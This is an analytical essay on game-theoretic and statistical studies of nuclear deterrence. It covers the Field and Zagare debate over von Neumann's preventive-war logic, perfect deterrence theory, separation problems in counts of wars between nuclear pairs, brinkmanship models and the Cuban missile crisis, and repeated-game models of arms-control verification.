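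John von Neumann, the co-founder of game theory, thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and wanted the United States to attack first. The economist Field argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014) that this view followed from game theory's usual assumptions. Field assumes that each side cares only about its own survival and gains, and that a first strike has some chance of destroying the opponent's weapons or its will to retaliate. The confrontation is then a Prisoner's Dilemma in which attacking is better whatever the other side does. The two sides play it only once, because another round would be impossible after the war.

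The predicted war never came, and Field counts this as a failed prediction. He finds that Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war, though neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. He also finds that advocates of preventive war lost the argument repeatedly, including during the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Many people cooperate in laboratory versions of the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma, he adds, which also contradicts the theory. He thinks deterrence worked because leaders were not purely self-regarding, and that game theory gives "little guidance" about conflict.

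Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field has blamed the whole method for a fault in one model. Zagare also doubts that von Neumann had the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. William Poundstone, whose book is Field's main source on this point, thought von Neumann more likely saw a contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Zagare's more important objection is that nobody can retaliate in the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side chooses without seeing what the other does. He keeps Field's ranking of outcomes (4 for winning, 3 for the status quo, 2 for war, 1 for losing) but lets a state that waited respond to an attack. That state gets 2 by retaliating and 1 by giving in, so it retaliates. The attacker then gets 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it had under the status quo. Mutual waiting is now an equilibrium, because each side would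 want to carry out its threat to retaliate. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects an attack gets 2 whether it attacks too or waits and retaliates.

This version assumes that retaliation always works, but Field assumed that it might not. Let *q* be the probability that a surprise attack disarms the victim, and treat the rankings as numerical payoffs. Attacking an opponent that waits is then worth 4q + 2(1 − q), which is more than the 3 from waiting if *q* is above one half. Attacking is then better whatever the opponent does, and von Neumann's conclusion holds again. If *q* is lower, the best response is to wait if the opponent waits and attack if it attacks, so the game is a Stag Hunt. With the much worse payoff for war used earlier, the threshold rises from one half to about 99 per cent. The disagreement between Field and Zagare therefore depends heavily on how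 likely a first strike was to succeed and how terrible leaders thought a war would be. Zagare also reports that peaceful equilibria still exist when each side is unsure whether the other would retaliate.

Field shows that the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong model of the Cold War. If von Neumann relied on it, he made a forecast that failed. Zagare shows that rational, self-interested leaders could have kept the peace, so the absence of war does not refute rational choice in general. But decades of peace are not evidence for his own model either, because it allows both peace and war. He grants in a footnote that showing deterrence to be compatible with rational choice does not make it "robust or all-but-certain".

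Neither argument settles why the leaders held back, because their refusal to attack fits both. Zagare sees Eisenhower as a rational, self-regarding man who saw that an attack would be a mistake. Field takes American restraint as a sign that rational, self-regarding men do not make the decision whether to attack.

### Perfect deterrence theory

To replace the classical theory, Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour built one in which every actor must choose rationally at every step, including steps it never expects to reach. In their theory, a threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the opponent worse off than under the status quo, and credible if the threatener would rather carry it out than give way.

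In the simplest game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, a defender concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. Analysts solve the game by working backwards from the last choice.

| What the two sides prefer | Challenger's last choice | Defender's reply to a demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither would rather fight than give way | Back down | Resist | No demand |
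| Only the challenger would rather fight than give way | Fight | Concede | Demand succeeds |
| Both would rather fight than give way, and the challenger prefers war to the status quo | Fight | Resist | War |

Deterrence works in the top row even though the defender's threat is not credible. The challenger knows that it would itself back down, so it never makes the demand. In the bottom row, the defender's threat is entirely credible, but deterrence fails because the threatened action would not hurt the challenger enough.

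Classical deterrence theorists expect peace to become more secure as war becomes more damaging, but Zagare and Kilgour, in their perfect deterrence theory, expect further damage to stop helping beyond a certain point and to make the protection of allies less reliable. Classical theorists also regard equal power as stable, whereas perfect deterrence theory implies that a relationship dominated by one satisfied state is often more stable.

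Some evidence supports the new theory. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that imposed settlements lasted longer than negotiated ones, as the theory implies. The result held after they allowed for relative strength and for whether the conflict had ended decisively. Quackenbush later tested the theory's predictions of outcomes for particular pairs of states and found them "generally supported". Zagare reports these results in a summary of support for his own theory. Some of the other findings he cites are unsurprising, such as that satisfied states start fewer conflicts.

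Senese and Quackenbush mostly studied years before nuclear weapons existed, so their result provides little evidence about whether those weapons prevent war. In the theory's fuller models, the players are unsure of each other's preferences. These models always have a peaceful equilibrium, but they usually also have others that allow war.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Other researchers have compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons instead of analyzing games. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war are more likely when only one does. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller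 noted that earlier work implied such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to do so.

That enormous number is a product of the calculation. Rauchhaus's data contain 805 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) in which both states had nuclear weapons, and no wars among them. Standard software looks for the effect that makes the data most likely. When there are no wars at all, a larger reduction always fits better, so there is no best estimate and the software stops at some very large number. Statisticians call this problem separation, and *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) explains that it makes the usual estimates unreasonably large.

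The raw counts are much less dramatic. In *Separation and Rare Events*, Beiser-McGrath (2020) counts 62 wars in Rauchhaus's data over about 454,800 dyad-years in which at most one state had nuclear weapons, or 1.4 per 10,000. At that rate, the 805 dyad-years with two nuclear states would produce an average of 0.11 wars, so there would be about a nine in ten chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

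That comparison understates the evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, because most of the other pairs had no reason to fight. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out in *No paradox here?* that such tests give Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. If the nuclear pairs would have fought once per 100 dyad-years without their weapons, we would expect eight wars, and the chance of none would be about three in 10,000. But that rate is probably too high, since the nuclear pairs include allies such as France and Britain, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data had no conflict at all. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often these states would have fought without nuclear weapons, which nobody observed.

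A single war also changes the result. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India fought Pakistani forces that had crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for counting a conflict as a war. One war in 805 dyad-years is a rate of about 12 per 10,000, nine times the rate for the other pairs, which would suggest that nuclear weapons make war more likely.

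The data contain no war between two nuclear states, but a common correction for separation amounts, in the simplest case, to adding half a case to every cell of the table. Half a war in 806 dyad-years gives nuclear pairs a rate of about 6 per 10,000, more than four times the rate for the other pairs. Beiser-McGrath recommends a different correction, which keeps the estimated effect in the same direction as the data. Bell and Miller used a correction of this general kind, and *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey 2017) found that the most widely used one often shrinks an effect more than even a highly sceptical researcher would. Bell and Miller's finding of no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, though it does remove the support for an enormous one.

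Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's work and found a robust deterrent effect. Nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the target of military disputes, most of which fall far short of war. Suh did not show that two nuclear states are less likely to fight a war with each other. He also found that Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive depended on pooling all pairs of states.

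### Do nuclear weapons permit smaller wars?

Rauchhaus also reported support for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states that feel safe from nuclear war are freer to fight smaller conflicts. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the logic in 1965. During the Cold War, American strategists worried that a Soviet Union confident of avoiding nuclear war might feel free to invade Western Europe.

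*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), uses a game to model how the ability to disarm an opponent affects conventional war. If state A could destroy state B's arsenal by striking first, A would be tempted to do so once any fighting began, and B would want to fire before it lost its weapons. Both foresee this, so they avoid even a small war. If neither can disarm the other, a conventional war can stay conventional, which makes it more attractive. The game has another equilibrium, in which any challenge would lead to nuclear war, so neither state makes one. Kroenig and Trager set it aside partly because nuclear powers have fought small conflicts.

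They then tested the idea on pairs of nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, counting a pair as stable if each could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Disputes occurred in 10 per cent of the yearly observations of stable pairs and 4 per cent of those of unstable pairs. Their headline figure, a 950 per cent increase, comes from a statistical model with all other conditions set to their averages. The estimated yearly probability of a dispute rises from 0.05 per cent for unstable pairs to 0.5 per cent for stable ones, but the uncertainty ranges are very wide. They run from less than one in a billion to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs, and from less than one in a million to 3.4 per cent for stable pairs. The raw difference, a factor of about two and a half, is a better guide to what they observed. There were only 46 disputes, including threats and shows of force.

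Hostile states may also build long-range weapons because they expect conflict. To check this, Kroenig and Trager removed the superpowers, India and Pakistan from the data, and the association remained. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since China, for example, had more than one nuclear rival.

Robert Powell, another game theorist, built a model that predicts similar behaviour for nearly the opposite reason. In his model, using more conventional force raises the risk of nuclear escalation. A strong state may therefore hold back, and a weaker state that cares more about the issue can start a small fight without facing the full response. The danger of nuclear war makes the small fight possible in Powell's model, whereas safety from nuclear war makes it possible in Kroenig and Trager's. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that models of Powell's type can reverse their prediction,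 but consider such cases exceptional. Frequent fighting between nuclear rivals would be consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them would require checking whether fighting increases or decreases as the rivals' arsenals become more secure.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to estimate how much rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. Their method, synthetic control, combines other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose past conflict resembles that of the real one. They then compare the two after both real rivals have acquired the bomb. Only one of three cases fitted the paradox:

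| Pair | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower |

None of this evidence is decisive. The data end in 2010, so they cover only four years of the North Korean case after 2006 and miss the 2020 border clash between China and India. For India and Pakistan, more than half of the artificial pair comes from Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979. The calm between Egypt and Israel after 1990 is therefore a doubtful guide to how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. Scholars also study India and Pakistan so closely because they seem to fit the paradox, which makes them a poor test of it.

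Since their 1998 nuclear tests, India and Pakistan have fought at Kargil and gone through military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and May 2025, according to a list by Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat. In May 2025 they exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days and then stopped. The stability-instability paradox predicts this pattern of repeated fighting without a full-scale war, and it deserves some credit because Snyder stated it decades before these crises. But a forecaster who knew only that the two countries had fought over Kashmir in 1947–48 and 1965 could also have predicted more violence.

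Sood thinks nuclear deterrence "undoubtedly" helped prevent a full-scale conflict between India and Pakistan after 1998. The dates alone don't show this, because the two countries had already gone 27 years without a full-scale war when they tested their weapons, and they have now gone about 28 years without one since.

India had sent troops into Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, but during the 1999 Kargil war its cabinet forbade its forces to cross the line dividing Kashmir, according to *Conditional restraint* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article argues that nuclear deterrence was not the reason. India's army chief at the time said that the government wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion was too weak a motive to explain the restraint, given the angry public and an approaching election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal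 restrained India. He grants that no public statement proves it.

*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb (2026)* attributes the mixed results of earlier studies to their neglect of indirect conflicts. If nuclear rivals fight through proxies, all these counts of direct clashes will understate how much limited war there is.

### How much risk a clean record allows

No nuclear-armed rivals have fought a nuclear war in about 80 years. Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)^80. To find the largest risk that the record does not rule out at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

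p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

A risk of 3.7 per cent a year is therefore barely compatible with the record, and it would make a nuclear war about 95 per cent likely over the next 80 years. The actual risk could be much lower. A risk of 1 per cent a year would produce 80 years without a nuclear war 45 per cent of the time, and a risk of 0.1 per cent would do so 92 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a nuclear war.

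Counting pairs of states seems to give a much lower limit of about 0.4 per cent per pair per year, using the same formula with no war in 805 dyad-years. But this treats every year of peace between Britain and France as evidence about the superpowers, and it assumes that whether one pair goes to war is independent of whether another does.

The yearly risk was surely not constant either. It was presumably higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet year of the 1990s. If it varied, the 3.7 per cent limit applies roughly to the average over the whole period, and the current risk could be well above or below it.

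Bayes's theorem can combine the record with other beliefs about the risk. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2018) applies it to four quantities that affect the probability of nuclear war. For a simpler example, suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of 80 peaceful years is 0.20 at the higher risk and 0.92 at the lower. After seeing the record, this person should give the higher risk a probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.92), or about 18 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent sure of the higher risk should still give it about 66 per cent.

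## Nuclear threats and brinkmanship in crises

Some governments have practiced brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by deliberately raising a risk of nuclear war that both sides share and only partly control. Scholars disagree about whether it works, especially for compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent change what it is already doing. Getting a rival to remove missiles is usually harder than persuading it not to install them, because removing them means visibly giving in.

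### Risk as a threat

A government that expects to lose its own cities in a nuclear war can't credibly threaten to start one deliberately. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance" instead. The government does something that might get out of hand, such as blockading a coast, and the danger lasts until one side gives way. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, the other may give in.

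Robert Powell built a formal model of brinkmanship in the late 1980s. Two states take turns, and at each turn a state either yields or stays in by adding some risk of disaster. The contest resembles an auction in which the states bid with risk, and each drops out when the risk reaches the most it will accept.

Suppose a state values winning at 10, yielding at 0 and disaster at −100, and staying in the crisis for one more step carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the state is sure that its opponent will then yield, the step is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the state takes it. Usually it isn't sure. If the opponent will yield with probability *s*, and the state plans to yield itself otherwise, the step is worth 9.5*s* − 5, which is better than yielding now only if *s* is above about 53 per cent.

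Even a state certain of winning would accept a risk of at most 10/(10 + 100), or 9.1 per cent, in one step. This limit measures its resolve. Either doubling the stake to 20 or halving the damage to −50 raises the limit to 16.7 per cent. The model therefore predicts that resolve decides who wins, and that a larger arsenal helps only if it changes the risk a side will bear. Extra weapons that halved the damage from retaliation would help a great deal, but if they reduced it only from −100 to −95, the limit would rise to just 9.5 per cent.

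If both states knew each other's limits, the less resolved one would give way at once and there would be no crisis. Crises happen in the model because each side has to guess the other's limit, and a wrong guess can make the more resolved side lose. To stay in, a state with a stake of 20 needs only a 26 per cent chance that its opponent will yield, but it will quit if it puts that chance at 20 per cent. The prediction about resolve therefore describes a tendency over many crises. Testing it requires measuring resolve from evidence that predates the crisis, rather than inferring it from who won.

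Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of the mechanism in a survey experiment. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Threats that an automated system would carry out had some further advantage, as Schelling's logic implies, but its size varied across the three samples. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to risk a war.

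### Do larger arsenals win crises?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent will run more risk, even if both sides could retaliate, because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. He tested this on 20 crises from the Korean War to the Indian-Pakistani crisis of 2001. He divided the crises into pairs of states and recorded the result for each member, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more weapons achieved its goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the side with fewer.

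*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), in the same journal issue, found no advantage from having nuclear weapons. It studied more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, many of them by states without nuclear weapons. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich 2017), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, gives the success rates as 20 per cent for nuclear states and 32 per cent for others. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are no good for seizing disputed territory, and that using them would harm the attacker more than most disputes would justify.

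The two sides then argued on a political science blog. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, objected that Kroenig had counted the same events more than once. They compared entering the Cuban missile crisis as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat to listing every respondent in an exit poll twice. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that he needed an entry for each state because both sides can achieve their goals, or neither. Counting by crisis instead, he found that at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of the crises, and at least one inferior state did in 20 per cent.

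Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that duplicate entries make a result look more certain than it is, but the difference remains without them. In their own list, the superior side won ten of the 20 crises, which they compare to a coin flip. Eight of the other ten had no winner, though, and the inferior side won only two. If arsenals made no difference and the crises were independent, 12 victories would split at least that unevenly about 4 per cent of the time.

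Sechser and Fuhrmann's objection about alliances is more damaging. They count the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory over the United States, which had more weapons. In Kroenig's data, the crisis also supplies four entries that support his theory, because the Soviet Union had more weapons than Britain or France. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig replied that allies' weapons can't simply be added together, since the United States opposed Britain and France over Suez in 1956. He also reported that his main result held when he removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector. His point about adding weapons holds for Suez but not for Berlin, where the Western allies were on the same side.

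Kroenig noted that in 10 of the 29 statistical models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix, having nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly less successful, and he took this as a sign that their data were bad. They replied that bargaining theory does not imply that strength predicts who wins, and that scholars should use data to reject theories instead of using theories to reject data.

Neither data set is a good test of brinkmanship, because most of the cases involve no nuclear threat. Kroenig counts the 1964 Congo crisis as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had only helped Belgian paratroopers rescue hostages and had demanded nothing from Moscow. Sechser and Fuhrmann's ten successes by nuclear states include the return of Haiti's president to power in 1994. They also count the Serbian withdrawal of heavy artillery from Sarajevo as three of the ten,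 one each for the United States, France and Britain.

### Who stays in a crisis

Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps drew conclusions their cases can't support, because selection effects operate at every step of a crisis. By the time a state makes a nuclear threat, the targets still holding out are unusually committed or unusually strong.

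Suppose that in 100 disputes the challenger has far more nuclear weapons than the target, and in another 100 the two are equal. Against the superior challengers, 80 targets give way before any nuclear threat is made. The other 20 care so much about the issue that a nuclear threat works on only half of them. Against the equal challengers, 40 targets give way before a threat, and a threat works on half of the remaining 60. The superior challengers therefore get their way in 90 disputes and the equal ones in 70. Someone who counted only the nuclear threats would miss this difference and conclude that superiority was useless, because the threats succeed 50 per cent of the time in both groups.

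Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, since a challenger may not make a threat when it expects a refusal. Downes and Glaser consider the statistical checks for selection in both 2013 studies inadequate. They also disagree with Fearon's conclusion that the most believable threats should fail most often among observed crises. They argue that if both sides remaining in a crisis are highly committed, the outcome should be a toss-up that depends on the signals they send during the crisis.

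They make an exception for surprises. A target that never expected a nuclear threat could not have taken the nuclear balance into account beforehand, so the balance should affect what it does next. In a draft of the article, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they list every case since 1945 in which they think a state combined a demand for change with a nuclear threat:

| Year | Threat by and against | Demand | Surprise? | Success? |
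|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Yes | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Yes | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | No | No |
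| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | No | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for superpower troops | Yes | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No | No |

Three successes in ten cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The count also depends on how cases are coded. Berlin in 1961 is coded here as a Soviet failure because the Western powers stayed, but it is a Soviet victory in the data that Kroenig and his critics argued over. Japan surrendered after the Soviet Union had also attacked it, so how much the bomb contributed is uncertain.

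The two threats against China are the most useful comparison, because the states and the demand stayed the same. In June 1969 Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China still refused to talk. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a real strike. The head of the CIA leaked these inquiries, Chinese leaders came to fear an imminent attack, and China agreed to negotiate. Only the more alarming threat brought China to talks, as brinkmanship theory predicts, although China conceded nothing in them.

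Downes and Glaser use two routes to a threat and six factors to explain these ten threats, so a good fit is not very surprising. They also doubt that any state has ever made a major concession because it foresaw a nuclear threat. If they are right, few states have conceded early because of the nuclear balance, so few such concessions are missing from the counts, and selection has hidden less of the balance's effect than in the example above.

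### The Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade. American forces prepared to invade and raised their nuclear alert twice, the second time to one step below the highest level. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

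A brinkmanship model describes the Cuban missile crisis as a contest in which the United States kept raising the risk of war until the Soviet Union reached its limit. Evidence from Soviet archives partly supports this account. By the morning of 25 October, Khrushchev had concluded that keeping the missiles in Cuba would lead to nuclear war. His demands also changed with his fear of an attack. When he learned of the second alert, he asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack followed, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

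Downes and Glaser report that news of the second alert, the nuclear threat in their table, reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw. Khrushchev feared an invasion that would escalate. The 2025 model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, in which a conventional conflict can become a nuclear one by accident, describes that fear better than a model of nuclear alerts does. *Threading the Needle* (2025) puts more weight on whether the challenger has a limited conventional option that would work, and the United States had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. It also had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Because so many theories predict an American success, the Soviet withdrawal does little to show which of them is right.

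The success was also smaller than it looked. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters, and his officials hid the trade for years. Scholars who modelled the crisis before the trade became known were explaining an outcome that had not happened. In the simple brinkmanship model one side wins everything at stake, but here both leaders made concessions to end the danger. If Cuba counts as a draw, the superior side's lead in the list of 20 crises falls from ten against two to nine against two, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance rises from about 4 to about 7 per cent.

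Later evidence also showed that the two leaders controlled little of the risk. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy did not order the strike. Soviet forces on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and Washington did not know the warheads were there.

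On the same day, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said decades later that the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other Soviet submariners have doubted parts of this story.

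Schelling had warned that events in a crisis can escape the leaders' control, and these incidents support his warning. But a danger that neither leader knows about can't pressure either of them to yield. It can also lead them to overvalue escalation. In the earlier example, a step with a 5 per cent risk was worth 4.5 to a state that was sure of winning. If the true risk was 15 per cent, the same step was worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and the state should have yielded.

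Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, make a related criticism of theories that explain crises by counting weapons. They argue that the Cuban missile crisis could have gone nuclear if one person, Arkhipov, had judged differently, and that no head of state controlled this risk. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba, and Arkhipov was on only one of them. Preble and Ruiz are arguing against a larger American arsenal, but their criticism applies to any model in which leaders set the level of risk. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott attribute part of the chance in brinkmanship to individual differences in risk tolerance and emotional self-control.

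## Arms control as repeated cooperation

In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Such a promise can last in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though not in one played only once. By the 1980s, as O'Neill recounts, scholars were using the repeated game to argue about whether rival states can cooperate with no authority above them. The game also gives an exact condition for an arms agreement to last, which depends heavily on how soon each side would find out about cheating.

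### How soon cheating must come to light

A state's yearly payoff is *T* if it cheats while the other side complies, *R* if both comply, *P* if both arm, and *S* if it complies while the other cheats. The discount factor δ is the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts the relationship will continue. A perfectly patient government that sees a 10 per cent chance each year of the relationship ending has a δ of 0.9.

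Suppose each side complies until it sees the other cheat and then arms for good. Complying forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* this year and *P* in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, δ must be at least one half for complying to be worth as much as cheating. If δ is 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

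This assumes that the other side responds after one year. If cheating goes unseen for *k* years, the cheater collects *T* for all of them, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the agreement holds only if cheating comes to light within about six and a half years. The limit shrinks quickly when cheating pays more or the future counts for less:

| Discount factor | Longest safe delay if T = 5 | Longest safe delay if T = 9 |
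|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |

With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of exposure each year is enough to deter cheating. A year of cheating gains 2, while exposure reduces the cheater's payoff by 2 in every later year, a loss with a present value of 18.

The agreement fails, though, if both sides know which year will be its last. Nothing deters cheating in that year, so neither side has any cooperation to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

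The model predicts that rivals can limit weapons they can see, that limits on hidden weapons will fail, and that agreements weaken when the parties stop expecting to deal with each other in the future. It doesn't predict that rivals will agree whenever they could, because permanent arming is also an equilibrium, so a missing agreement is poor evidence against the model. The model also leaves out honest mistakes. A state that arms permanently after a false alarm ends an agreement that neither side had broken. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, include imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the obstacles to ending an arms race.

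### Treaties on visible and hidden weapons

The 1963 treaty banned the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from outside. Explosions in the air, under water or in space leave traces far away, but an underground test can look like an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, the United States wanted at least seven, and they left underground tests out of the treaty. Neither country has tested in the atmosphere since, but both kept testing underground for decades. This fits the model well, but public alarm about radioactive fallout would also explain it, since most of the fallout from an underground test stays underground.

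*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares the agreements of 1972 with a failed attempt in 1964, when the superpowers discussed freezing their missiles, bombers and missile defences. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections a freeze required, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. In 1972 the two governments instead limited missile launchers, which each could count by satellite without the other's help. They did not limit the missiles themselves or the number of warheads on each.

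Satellites explain why the 1972 limits applied to launchers. They explain less convincingly why agreement became possible, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority, but by 1972 it had caught up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers an explanation without a formal model, arguing that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty on missile defences for disarmament, stability and American advantage at once.

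Biological weapons are much harder to detect. The 1972 convention bans them but provides for no routine inspections, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979 and made American officials suspicious. But Western governments learned the programme's extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs above and a δ of 0.9, cheating for 14 years before exposure is worth about 41, compared with 30 for complying.

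The model correctly predicts the cheating but doesn't explain why the convention existed. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military use. For a government that believes this, *T* is no higher than *R*. It complies whatever the other side does, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

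### When inspectors see too much

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, although a state that complies ought to welcome inspectors, since they can only confirm its good behaviour. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that had already stopped. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

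Their model adds this danger to the problem of detection. State A wants to prevent state B from arming. Each year, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or acts against B through war, sanctions or arming in return. B chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to fund an attempt to develop a new weapon. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as B does not arm.

Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds within the year, and τ the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B will not cheat in secret if

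δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (value the deal saves) ≥ δλ × (B's gain from the weapon) − (cost of an attempt)

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the whole dispute is worth 10 over all years. Without a deal, the two fight immediately, leaving 6 for A and 3 for B and destroying 1. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A newly armed B could secure 7, a gain of 4. The condition then requires A to detect at least 61 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. A deal needs no inspectors if satellites and spies can achieve that rate.

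If they can't, B has to let in inspectors, who may also learn how to attack it. B can always expel them and start arming, which is worth about 3.3 to it. All later years together are worth 9 today, so at most 5.7 is left for A. Fighting next year is worth 5.7 to A today if it is worth 6.3 when it happens. Inspections that raise the value of fighting to A from 6 to 6.2 therefore leave room for a deal. If they raise it to 6.5, no division satisfies both sides, however good the inspectors are at catching cheating.

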